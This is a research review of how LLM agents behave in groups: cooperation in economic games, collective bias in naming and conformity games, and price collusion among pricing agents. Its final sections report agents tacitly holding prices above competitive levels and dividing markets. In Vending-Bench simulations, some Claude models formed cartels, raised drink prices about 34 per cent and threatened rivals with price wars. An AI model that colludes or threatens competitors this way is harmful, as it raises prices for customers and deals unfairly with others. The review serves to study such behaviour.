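The follow-up's measure of cooperation is also imperfect. It adds the two agents' penalties and treats a lower total as more cooperation. In the harsh version, two cooperators get penalties of 5 each, while a defector gets 0 and its victim gets 10. The total is therefore 10 whether both agents cooperate or one exploits the other. Counting how often both agents cooperate would avoid this problem.

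### Cooperation and fairness

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents built on Gemini Pro can move away from the Nash equilibrium towards outcomes that are better for both agents. In their resource-allocation game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each receives a share proportional to its bid and pays the bid. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but gains 0.9.

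The agents lowered their bids, but the prompt had encouraged them to. Under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", it explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, then suggested bidding well below the equilibrium, matching low bids and punishing high ones. When told to maximise only the current round's gain, the agents played the equilibrium. The experiment shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but gives little evidence about whether they would choose one unprompted.

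In the Cournot game, each of two agents values a unit at 15, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they take. In equilibrium each takes 5 and gains 25. Their joint gain is highest when each takes 3.75 and gains about 28.1. Both agents began at 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round five both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one agent take 5.625 in round six, the other went back up to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent cut its quantity to 2.5.

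Yao and colleagues explain this with a formula for what an agent appears to maximise:

own payoff + θ × (other's payoff) − (γ/2) × (difference in quantities)²

Here θ is the weight on the other agent's payoff, and γ is the weight on taking equal amounts. If γ is zero, an agent that takes 4 when its opponent takes 5 has a θ of 0.4. But a single choice gives only one equation for two unknown weights, so the researchers set γ to zero when the agents cooperate and θ to zero when they retaliate. The weights therefore describe the behaviour but don't show what caused it.

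The case for fairness also rests on the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), which often compares the two sides' gains. Two other results support it. When one agent valued the resource slightly more than the other, both still acted alike, and they switched to selfish best replies only when the gap was large. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when agents saw only the total quantity, although the total is all they need to calculate their payoffs.

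Self-interest could explain much of this. An agent that sees only the total can't tell who stopped cooperating, which makes cooperation harder to enforce whether or not the agents care about fairness. Cooperation also faded near the end. One agent took 4.5 in round nine, and in round ten an agent played its selfish best reply. An agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have had no reason to stop in the last round. Slightly unequal agents behaved equally, which is better evidence for fairness, though they may have assumed that their opponent was like them.

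Cobben and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In 12,255 pieces of reasoning, four models more often expressed concern for total welfare or for the worse-off player before good joint outcomes, and more often talked about maximising their own payoff before bad ones. This is a correlation, and written reasoning may not reflect what led to the choice. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs about a game were usually less accurate than the information in their internal activity.

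Choices give more direct evidence of an agent's motives if the tester picks games in which different motives favour different actions. Suppose an agent can choose 5 for each player, or 5 for itself and 9 for the other player. A selfish agent is indifferent, one that wants equality takes the first option, and one that wants the highest total takes the second. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 500 random scenarios per game, varying the initial inequality, the returns and the partner's behaviour.

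### Do models just recognise textbook games?

Models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a test might measure recall of textbook answers. Buscemi and colleagues tried to rule this out by presenting the game as a story about plane-crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high, but when asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports similar results for disguised versions of noughts and crosses and Nim. Models often named the original game, and their play was largely unchanged.

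*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason rather than recall answers, because they meet new situations in tournaments, play in different styles despite presumably similar training text, and explain how they adapt. The styles are weak evidence, since developers train their models differently. Testing models on games with new payoffs is a stronger control. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on freshly generated games, which they could not have memorised. The models could then solve small games hidden inside much larger tables if the added options were clearly bad, which shows they had learned more than stored answers, but they failed when the added options were random.

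It matters less that an agent recognises a test game if it would also recognise the situation in deployment. The greater danger is that agents behave differently in a bare game than in a realistic one. In prisoner's dilemmas from Cobben and colleagues, models cooperated 47 per cent of the time when they read a realistic story, but defected 91 per cent of the time when they saw only payoffs. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a story about autonomous weapons involves people whose losses are not included in the payoffs. Testers who want to predict how an agent will behave in use should therefore include prompts close to the ones it will receive.

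### Is departing from Nash equilibrium a fault?

The Nash equilibrium is a benchmark for self-interested play, not a standard of good conduct. People often depart from it. Affonso, for example, cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in one-round experiments. Models don't necessarily depart from it in the same way. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models with human players in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the models used rules of thumb similar to people's but applied them more rigidly.

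Whether a departure from equilibrium is welcome depends on whom it harms. The agents in the Cournot game gained by holding back the amounts they took. If sellers held back output, they would also gain, but their customers would pay higher prices. It is therefore better to report how far play is from equilibrium and, separately, who gains and loses from the difference. When only the label changes, a change in behaviour is easier to judge, because no difference in payoffs could justify it.

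## Testing whether interaction creates or reverses a bias

The naming game is the usual test of whether a group of language-model agents develops a bias that its members lack, or reverses one they have. Researchers first used the game to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone in charge.

### How the naming game works

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models as follows:

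1. The tester creates a group of agents from one model, gives each an empty memory, and fixes a pool of words, such as the letters Q and M.
2. The software picks two agents at random. Each sees the rules, the words in random order and its own memory, then names a word without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both words and the payoff. It holds the last five encounters, and older ones drop out.
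5. The software picks another pair. A population round consists of as many encounters as there are agents.
6. The run ends when nearly all recent encounters are matches. The tester notes the winning word, clears the memories and starts another run.

The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and doesn't mention a larger group. An agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

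A tester measures individual bias from the choices of agents with empty memories, and collective bias from the share of runs that end on each word. With two words and 40 runs, a standard test rejects chance at the 5 per cent level only if the split is 27 to 13 or wider.

Some collective bias is only a magnified individual bias. For example, if 24 agents each choose a certain word 60 per cent of the time and the group decides by majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties, the group chooses that word about 84 per cent of the time. Testing the agents individually would give some warning of this bias, but not of one that appears only when neutral agents form a group. Individual tests would be misleading if the group favoured the word its members choose less often on their own.

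### Biased groups of neutral agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama models. Most groups had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. Groups of every model settled on a shared convention, and all except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached a convention in about as many rounds, and groups that chose from all 26 letters reached one too.

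Some letters won much more often than others. With the full alphabet, groups consistently converged on A, which individual agents already preferred overwhelmingly. But when the pool had ten letters and no A, groups of Llama 2 and Claude agents still favoured particular letters, even though the agents had no significant preference at first.

The researchers traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, consistent with a coin toss. After one encounter, agents that had matched repeated their letter 99 per cent of the time, and agents that had failed to match switched 97 per cent of the time. The two letters were still about equally common at that point.

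The bias appeared in the third choice. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, agents' third choice was M 56 per cent of the time. M then appeared in more successful matches, which led more agents to use it.

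A bias also emerged with other wordings of the prompt, with random six-character strings instead of letters, and in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training. However, the prompt required models to answer before giving reasons, so that the explanation couldn't influence the choice. Models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

### A small model of the effect

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular language model. Each agent remembers the last three words it heard and chooses the majority word, except that when A is in a 2-to-1 minority, the agent still chooses A with probability b. Agents with empty memories choose either word with equal probability, so a test of first choices would find no bias.

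Let p be the share of A among the words in circulation. The share of A among the next choices is then

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + 3bp(1 − p)²

The three terms cover memories with three, two and one A. The share stays the same if p is 0 or 1, or if it equals

p* = (1 − 3b)/(2 − 3b)

This is the tipping point, above which A spreads until everyone uses it and below which it dies out. When b is 0, the tipping point is 0.5 by symmetry. When b is 0.1, it falls to 0.41, so a large population that starts evenly split always ends at A. If all agents update together, the share of A rises from 50 per cent to 54, 59, 66, 76, 87 and 96 per cent with successive updates.

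Small groups are less predictable because the agents' first choices are coin tosses, which often split unevenly in a small group. B starts on the winning side about 15 per cent of the time in a group of 24, where this requires at most nine agents to choose A. The chance falls to 4 per cent for 100 agents and practically zero for 1,000. These figures leave out later random encounters, which can also push a small group across the tipping point in either direction.

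The model can also produce a reversal. Suppose agents with empty memories choose A only 45 per cent of the time. Each prefers B, but 45 per cent is above the tipping point, so a large group still settles on A.

### How group size changes the outcome

The same three researchers and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras studied real models at many group sizes in their paper on group size effects, published in *PNAS* in August 2026. Flint and colleagues used GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They chose eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", and ran each combination 1,000 times with 24 agents.

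All three patterns appeared. For "American" and "Mexican", interaction amplified the agents' initial preference for "Mexican". For "White" and "African", agents with no initial preference formed groups that favoured "African". For "straight" and "gay", Llama agents initially preferred "straight", but their groups settled on "gay".

The direction of the bias depended on the model as well as the words. Agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his" at the start, but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", and GPT and Llama groups on "his". With 24 agents, Llama groups ended on the same word in almost every run, while GPT groups had only mild biases.

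Those mild biases grew with the size of the group. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" ended on "African" at these rates:

| Number of agents | Runs that ended on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Flint and colleagues found the same trend for every model and word pair, but the group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. It was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A word that never wins in 1,000 runs could still have up to about a 0.4 per cent chance of winning.

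A few groups did not reach agreement. Large Llama groups often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and some small Qwen groups failed with "husband" and "wife". Testers should report such runs separately, because leaving them out can make a group seem to agree more often than it does.

A tester who ran only three of the GPT agents would have seen a weak preference and missed the nearly certain outcome in a group of 100. In a statement from City St George's, University of London, Baronchelli therefore recommends testing a range of group sizes.

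### Replacing the model with a table

One population round with 10,000 agents would take 20,000 calls to a language model. Flint and colleagues therefore ran their large simulations using each model's policy, which lists the probability of each choice for every possible memory.

With two words, an encounter can leave four different records, since the agent and its partner each said one word or the other. A memory of up to five encounters therefore has

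1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible states. For each state, the researchers wrote the matching prompt and calculated the model's preference from its token probabilities. A simulated agent then looks up its memory in this table and draws a word at random with the stored probability.

Flint and colleagues checked the method using Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters. For each of 64 states, they compared the table with 1,000 direct answers. Four states differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about three. With ten words instead of two, the table would be far too large, because the same memory would have more than ten billion states.

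The table also leads to a mean-field model, which consists of equations for the average behaviour of a very large population where anyone may meet anyone. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave state k when they add a new encounter to their memory. In the second, xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and Pₖ(i, j), which comes directly from the table, is the chance that the first agent then moves to state k. For example, if the two agents say A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the first records a match on A with probability 0.48.

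Once a group fully agrees on either word, the equation normally predicts no further change. The researchers then calculated whether a small departure from agreement would shrink or grow. In Llama groups, departures from "Mexican" shrink and departures from "American" grow, so only agreement on "Mexican" can last. In GPT-4o groups, agreement on either "White" or "African" can last, but large groups settle on "African" because starting with empty memories leads them there.

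So a GPT-4o group that started with memories full of "White" could stay with "White". Tests that always start from empty memories would miss this, and agents in real use may well inherit a history. The equation also shows that departures from either "less" or "more" grow in large Llama groups, which explains why those groups never settled on either word.

The equation covers only very large, well-mixed groups of identical agents, so it doesn't apply to networks in which agents meet only some of the others. Finding the group size at which the outcome becomes certain requires simulations.

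### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how hard it is to overturn an established convention. They started with groups in which every memory contained only one word, then added agents that always said the other. Everyone switched if the number of added agents was above a critical value, while smaller numbers left the group in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents needed to make a group abandon its word ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Groups held on to the word they favoured more firmly than to the other, which Llama 3.1 groups abandoned without any committed agents. For comparison, the researchers cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25 per cent.

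The small model gives the same asymmetry. With b = 0.1, a very large population that agrees on B switches to A once about 7 per cent of its members always say A, whereas switching from A to B takes about 13 per cent who always say B.

The range from 2 to 67 per cent partly reflects differences in the tests. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three encounters, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. In those other groups, the switch also had to happen within 30 population rounds. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn, because the old word drops out of memory sooner. The difference between the two directions within one model is therefore better evidence than the ranking of models.

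### Separating conformity from bias

The naming game rewards agents for matching each other's choices. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tests whether agents follow a majority even without a reward. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone else's current choice and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree.

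Let m be the number of agents who support the first option minus the number who support the second, divided by the size of the group. For almost every model, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The boundary is at β = 1, but complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size. That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

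For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level required for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo at that size is limited because the researchers timed only one run.

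Larger groups fail to agree in the majority-following experiment, but they agree more predictably in the naming game. In the naming game, each agent reads only its own last five encounters, however large the group is. In the majority-following experiment, the list of choices gets longer with every additional agent, and most models respond less to a long list than to a short one. The effect of enlarging a group therefore depends on whether each agent also has more to read.

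De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added the agents' own bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

A tester can estimate both numbers by showing an agent many different majorities and recording its choices. The researchers did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including cats against dogs and rehabilitative against punitive justice. Their theory predicts that conformity can hold a large group on the option its members like less if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

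√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is 0.27. An agent with a bias that strong chooses its preferred option 74 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split. Even a fairly clear individual preference therefore may not rescue a group that starts on the other side.

In one experiment, groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split moved to gender self-identification, but when 90 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, virtually all groups stayed there. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups always returned to renewable energy. With Gemma, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for getting stuck, compared with about 30 per cent with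 GPT-5 mini.

A group can also get stuck in an opinion after temporary pressure. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect. The paper calls a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that the group has departed from the opinion it reaches from an even start, not that the opinion conflicts with human values.

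De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found much weaker conformity in three small open-weight models. The agents sat on a grid, saw the yes-or-no states of their four neighbours and chose a state of their own. De Nobili then fitted

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk)

where J measures the influence of neighbours and k is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no". The bias was much larger than J for all three models. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest measured influence, with a J of about 0.35 and an h of about 2.8 at the lowest temperature.

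The ratio of 8 compares the bias with J, the influence of a single neighbour, so De Nobili overstates the difference in concluding that bias dominates by nearly an order of magnitude. Four neighbours at "no" together contribute −1.4, half the size of the bias. An agent with four such neighbours would still choose "yes" 94 per cent of the time, so the main conclusion holds for this model and prompt. When such agents agree, they are mostly expressing the same preference, so their agreement is little better as evidence than one agent's answer. Agents that agree because they copy each other don't provide independent evidence either.

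### Drift in conversation

Agents in real systems usually exchange arguments rather than single words. *Unmasking Conversational Bias in AI Multiagent Systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2025; published in *PLOS One* in 2026) simulated echo chambers by giving all agents in a group the same view on a polarising topic and having them discuss it over several turns. NERDS (2026), Aiello's research group, reports that the agents drifted away from their assigned view, often towards liberal positions, and that standard tests of single models did not detect this bias.

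The length of a conversation may also shift an agent's views, since an instruction to hold a certain view could weaken over many turns and let the model's usual leaning return. A useful control is to have a lone agent write about the same topic for the same number of turns. If it drifts as far as the agents in the group, interaction contributed little to the drift.

Similar wording is also a poor measure of agreement. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a minority of persistently biased agents shifted the opinions of initially neutral agents. The agents' language became more alike, but real disagreement remained. Measuring only text similarity would have overestimated the consensus, so it is better to ask each agent for its position separately.

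### Do the results carry over to real decisions?

Experiments with arbitrary words leave out much of what matters in a real decision. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents in the majority-following study had no correct answer to find, no unequal information and no practical consequences to consider. An agent that knows nothing else about two options has little to base its choice on except what others chose. Good reasons for one option should act like a larger bias h and make the group harder to mislead, as they may have done for renewable energy.

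Flint and colleagues caution that a model's preference between two words in the naming game may change in a more natural setting. They also tested a version in which agents gave short justifications for their choices. Neutral agents still formed biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size, but it remains unknown whether reversals occur in that version.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) provides the best evidence on realistic tasks. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended stock portfolios. In another, six identical agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. The agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, so the first answers in each run serve as its baseline.

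At low sampling temperatures, modest initial biases grew into a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios became concentrated in American companies, and GPT-3.5 judges favoured answers written by GPT-3.5. The portfolios' returns also fell relative to a global index, and the judges agreed less with human ratings. The judging result is more convincing than the portfolio result, because American companies make up more than half of the world's stock-market value, so a high American share is not in itself a bias, and returns depend on the period chosen.

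Higher temperatures weakened the effect. Mixing agents with different temperatures also weakened it and improved performance on both tasks. In a simpler two-option game, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a less one-sided consensus than groups of three identical agents. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers also made the consensus less one-sided.

These results make it likely that groups can amplify biases in decisions with real stakes. There is much less evidence that groups reverse individual preferences in such decisions, or that the group sizes measured with word pairs apply to those decisions. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes follow-up research which suggests that models conform even to incorrect answers. For a task with a known answer, a tester can start some groups with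 a wrong majority and count how many switch to the correct answer.

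## Testing whether identical pricing agents raise prices together

A pricing game rewards each seller for undercutting the others, unlike the naming game, which rewards agents for agreeing. If identical agents all settle on a high price, something must therefore be keeping them from undercutting each other. In the basic test, copies of one agent set prices in a market for many rounds without exchanging messages, and researchers compare the resulting prices with the competitive and monopoly prices.

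### From Q-learning to language models

Economists first ran this test with much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation. The situation here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last. After each period, the program replaces its estimate for the price it chose with

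(1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

where a sets the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random.

The programs had no instructions to collude, but with enough time they learned to hold prices above the competitive level. Their strategies resembled rewards and punishments, and the punishments faded over several periods.

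Fish and colleagues explain that critics doubted pricing programs would raise prices together in real markets. One objection is that training takes a long time and costs a lot. With 15 possible prices, for example, two sellers can produce 225 pairs of prices, so each program has to learn 3,375 estimates, 15 for each pair, while its rival's behaviour keeps changing. The other is that competitors can easily exploit such programs. A language model is already trained, which answers the first objection, but answering the second requires tests against different kinds of rivals.

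### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with pairs of agents running GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They used the two-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They tested two prompts, each in 21 runs of 300 periods.

Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differed only in what followed:

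- The first prompt repeated that profit was the main goal and told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability.
- The second prompt allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It also told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that the strategy earned the most.

Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

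Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and each seller earned 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.7 under monopoly. This gives a collusion index of about 0.55. With the first prompt, prices were much higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

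Agents with the first prompt already knew that undercutting a competitor typically sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether it does, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. So the sentence about undercutting in the second prompt probably lowered prices by changing what the agents paid attention to.

The agents' written plans fit this explanation. Fish and colleagues sorted the 88,419 sentences in the plans into 20 groups by meaning. Agents with the first prompt wrote relatively more about keeping prices in a profitable range and reacting to the competitor, while agents with the second wrote relatively more about undercutting and exploring. Some plans also warned against price wars, and when the researchers planted such warnings in agents' notes, those agents set higher prices. But only 239 sentences, about one in 370, mentioned price wars.

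The first prompt could also raise prices for a less strategic reason. An agent told not to undermine profitability may avoid experimenting with low prices, because a price cut can look like a violation of that instruction.

### Other markets, a newer model and auctions

Fish and colleagues found that prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two agents had different prompts. The random demand was a mild test because each agent could still see its rival's price, and so could not mistake its rival's price cut for a fall in demand.

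Another version of the second prompt said that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, which should make high prices harder to sustain. But in 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without this instruction. The instruction didn't rule out cooperation, because it didn't specify a discount factor. In this market, the threat of a permanent return to competition can sustain the monopoly price whenever the discount factor is above about 0.39, so an agent could value the next period's profit at half of today's and still have reason to cooperate. Keppo and colleagues ran a stronger test by using a discount factor of 0, which gives future profit no value.

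In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the first prompt 21 times with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.2, which gives a collusion index of 0.43. Fish and colleagues describe both averages as about halfway between the benchmarks, but the average price is closer to 70 per cent of the way to monopoly. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, each would have earned 32.5 rather than 27.2, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, sellers or periods.

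GPT-5.2 agents earned less than GPT-4 agents did with the same prompt. The newer model may not be the only reason, because the researchers also moved the opening instructions to the system prompt, a separate part of the input where developers put standing instructions. The replication covered only the first prompt, so it doesn't show whether wording affects GPT-5.2 as strongly as it affected GPT-4.

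The researchers also tested GPT-4 in repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders valued the item equally. In equilibrium, both bid the full value, apart from a cent or so of rounding, and earn almost nothing. One prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Under the first prompt, each bidder earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, which implies an average winning bid of about 77 per cent of the value. Under the second, each earned only 0.6 per cent. There were 12 runs per prompt, too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large and, as in the pricing game, comes from a single change of emphasis in the prompt.

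### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game where two firms choose how much of each of two products to sell. The paper's current version covers six models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now old. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of it on sale. In the main setup, each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, saw the last 15 rounds, and could not send messages.

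The benchmarks for this game are:

| | Equilibrium | Each firm sells only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus relative to equilibrium | 1 | 0.67 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Lin and colleagues measure market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they split a market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. In equilibrium it would be about 0.54 here, since the firm with higher costs still sells more than a third of the total.

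In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the GPT-4.1 agents divided both markets completely. The index reached 1, and consumer surplus fell to 0.73 of its equilibrium level, most of the way to the 0.67 it would reach under full collusion. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers. Testers need both measures because a firm with a market to itself may still produce a lot and sell it cheaply.

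Even a firm that isn't trying to collude has a natural reason to specialise in the product that costs it less, so Lin and colleagues reduced the cost difference from 10 to 1. The firms would then sell nearly equal amounts in equilibrium, but a pair of GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets. The cost difference alone can't explain that result, although it comes from a single run.

Lin and colleagues also observed that agents never returned to a market they had left, and interpreted this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. In the main version, returning would raise a firm's profit for one round from 1,800 to at most 2,000. The agents may have stayed away because they expected retaliation, or they may never have discovered the gain. Forcing one agent to re-enter and recording the other's response would be a first step towards telling which explanation is right.

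### Could the agents simply be exploring badly?

The same doubt applies to the pricing results. Perhaps prices stay high because the agents never find the profitable price cut. How easy it is to miss depends on the price they have reached:

| Both sellers charge | Each earns | Most profitable cut | Seller who cuts earns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 30.1 | to 1.57 | 31.7 | 5% |
| 1.92 | 33.7 | to 1.66 | 41.2 | 22% |

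An agent pricing at 1.69, the average with Fish and colleagues' second prompt, could easily overlook a 5 per cent gain, especially while its rival's price is also changing. A 22 per cent gain is much harder to overlook.

Two of the findings support the objection. The prompt that encouraged bolder exploration led to lower prices. In some runs with the other prompt, prices rose above the monopoly level. Sellers who were good at colluding would not keep prices that high, because both would earn more by lowering them together.

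Identical agents can also mislead each other. Suppose two agents both raise their price from 1.47 to 1.60 at the same time. Each one's profit rises from 22.3 to 27.2, so each may conclude that a higher price is more profitable. If only one had raised its price, its profit would have fallen to 21.0. Agents that tend to try the same price changes at the same time could therefore move towards the monopoly price without any threat of punishment.

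GPT-4 explored well when it was the only seller, which counts against the objection. From period 101 onwards, it earned at least 99 per cent of the best possible profit in 96 per cent of periods. But a lone seller faces demand that never changes, which is easier to learn than demand that shifts with a rival's price. The short-sighted DeepSeek pairs in the study by Keppo and colleagues are better evidence, because they faced a rival and still settled almost exactly on the competitive price. So, at least for DeepSeek, high prices among patient agents are unlikely to come from an inability to find the price cut.

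Several further tests could separate the explanations in the two-seller market:

- Replace one seller with a program that always charges 1.92. If the agent ends near 1.66 against the program but stays near 1.92 against a copy of itself, poor exploration is an unlikely cause.
- After each round, show the agents what they would have earned at other prices. If prices then fall to 1.47, the agents had lacked information. If prices stay high, the agents are passing up a gain that they can see.
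- Let only one agent experiment at a time. If prices no longer rise, the earlier rise probably came from agents that moved together.
- Force one agent to cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for a few rounds. The other's most profitable reply for a single round is about 1.55. If it goes clearly below that and later returns to 1.92, punishment is a good explanation. If it ignores the cut, a threat is probably not what keeps prices up.

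Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause affects how prices are likely to change as models improve. Better exploration would lower prices that are high by mistake, whereas more capable agents might be better at sustaining high prices through threats.

### When agents can talk

Poor exploration can't explain high prices when agents agree on them in writing. For example, agents that Anthropic gave a private channel had agreed on price floors by the third round. Each game had three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost of 10. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and it proposed dividing the market by coordinating who would cover which niche.

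In the runs without a direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny. Whether this was collusion in the economic sense depends on the price they matched. If the products are identical, buyers choose the cheapest, and prices move in whole pennies, then three or more sellers have only two equilibria in which they all charge the same price, 10.00 and 10.01. Matching at 10.01 would therefore be fierce competition, unlike matching at 14. Anthropic's short description of the experiment doesn't give the price, so the runs with a private channel are the stronger evidence of collusion.

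Giving agents a way to message each other can be enough for them to fix prices. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes this happening in a simulated auction where the prompts explained how to send messages but gave no reason to send any.

### Price-fixing in business simulations

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs longer and more realistic simulations. In its Vending-Bench test, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

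Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models but still did so in some runs. In one run, it accepted a competitor's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened other sellers with a price war if they did not return to the agreed prices. In a market without messages, a tester has to infer such threats from price movements.

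Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these results by model:

| Date | Models | Test | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 business simulations | cartels in 9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 business simulations | cartels in 4 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 5 arena games | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
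| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 arena games | none |

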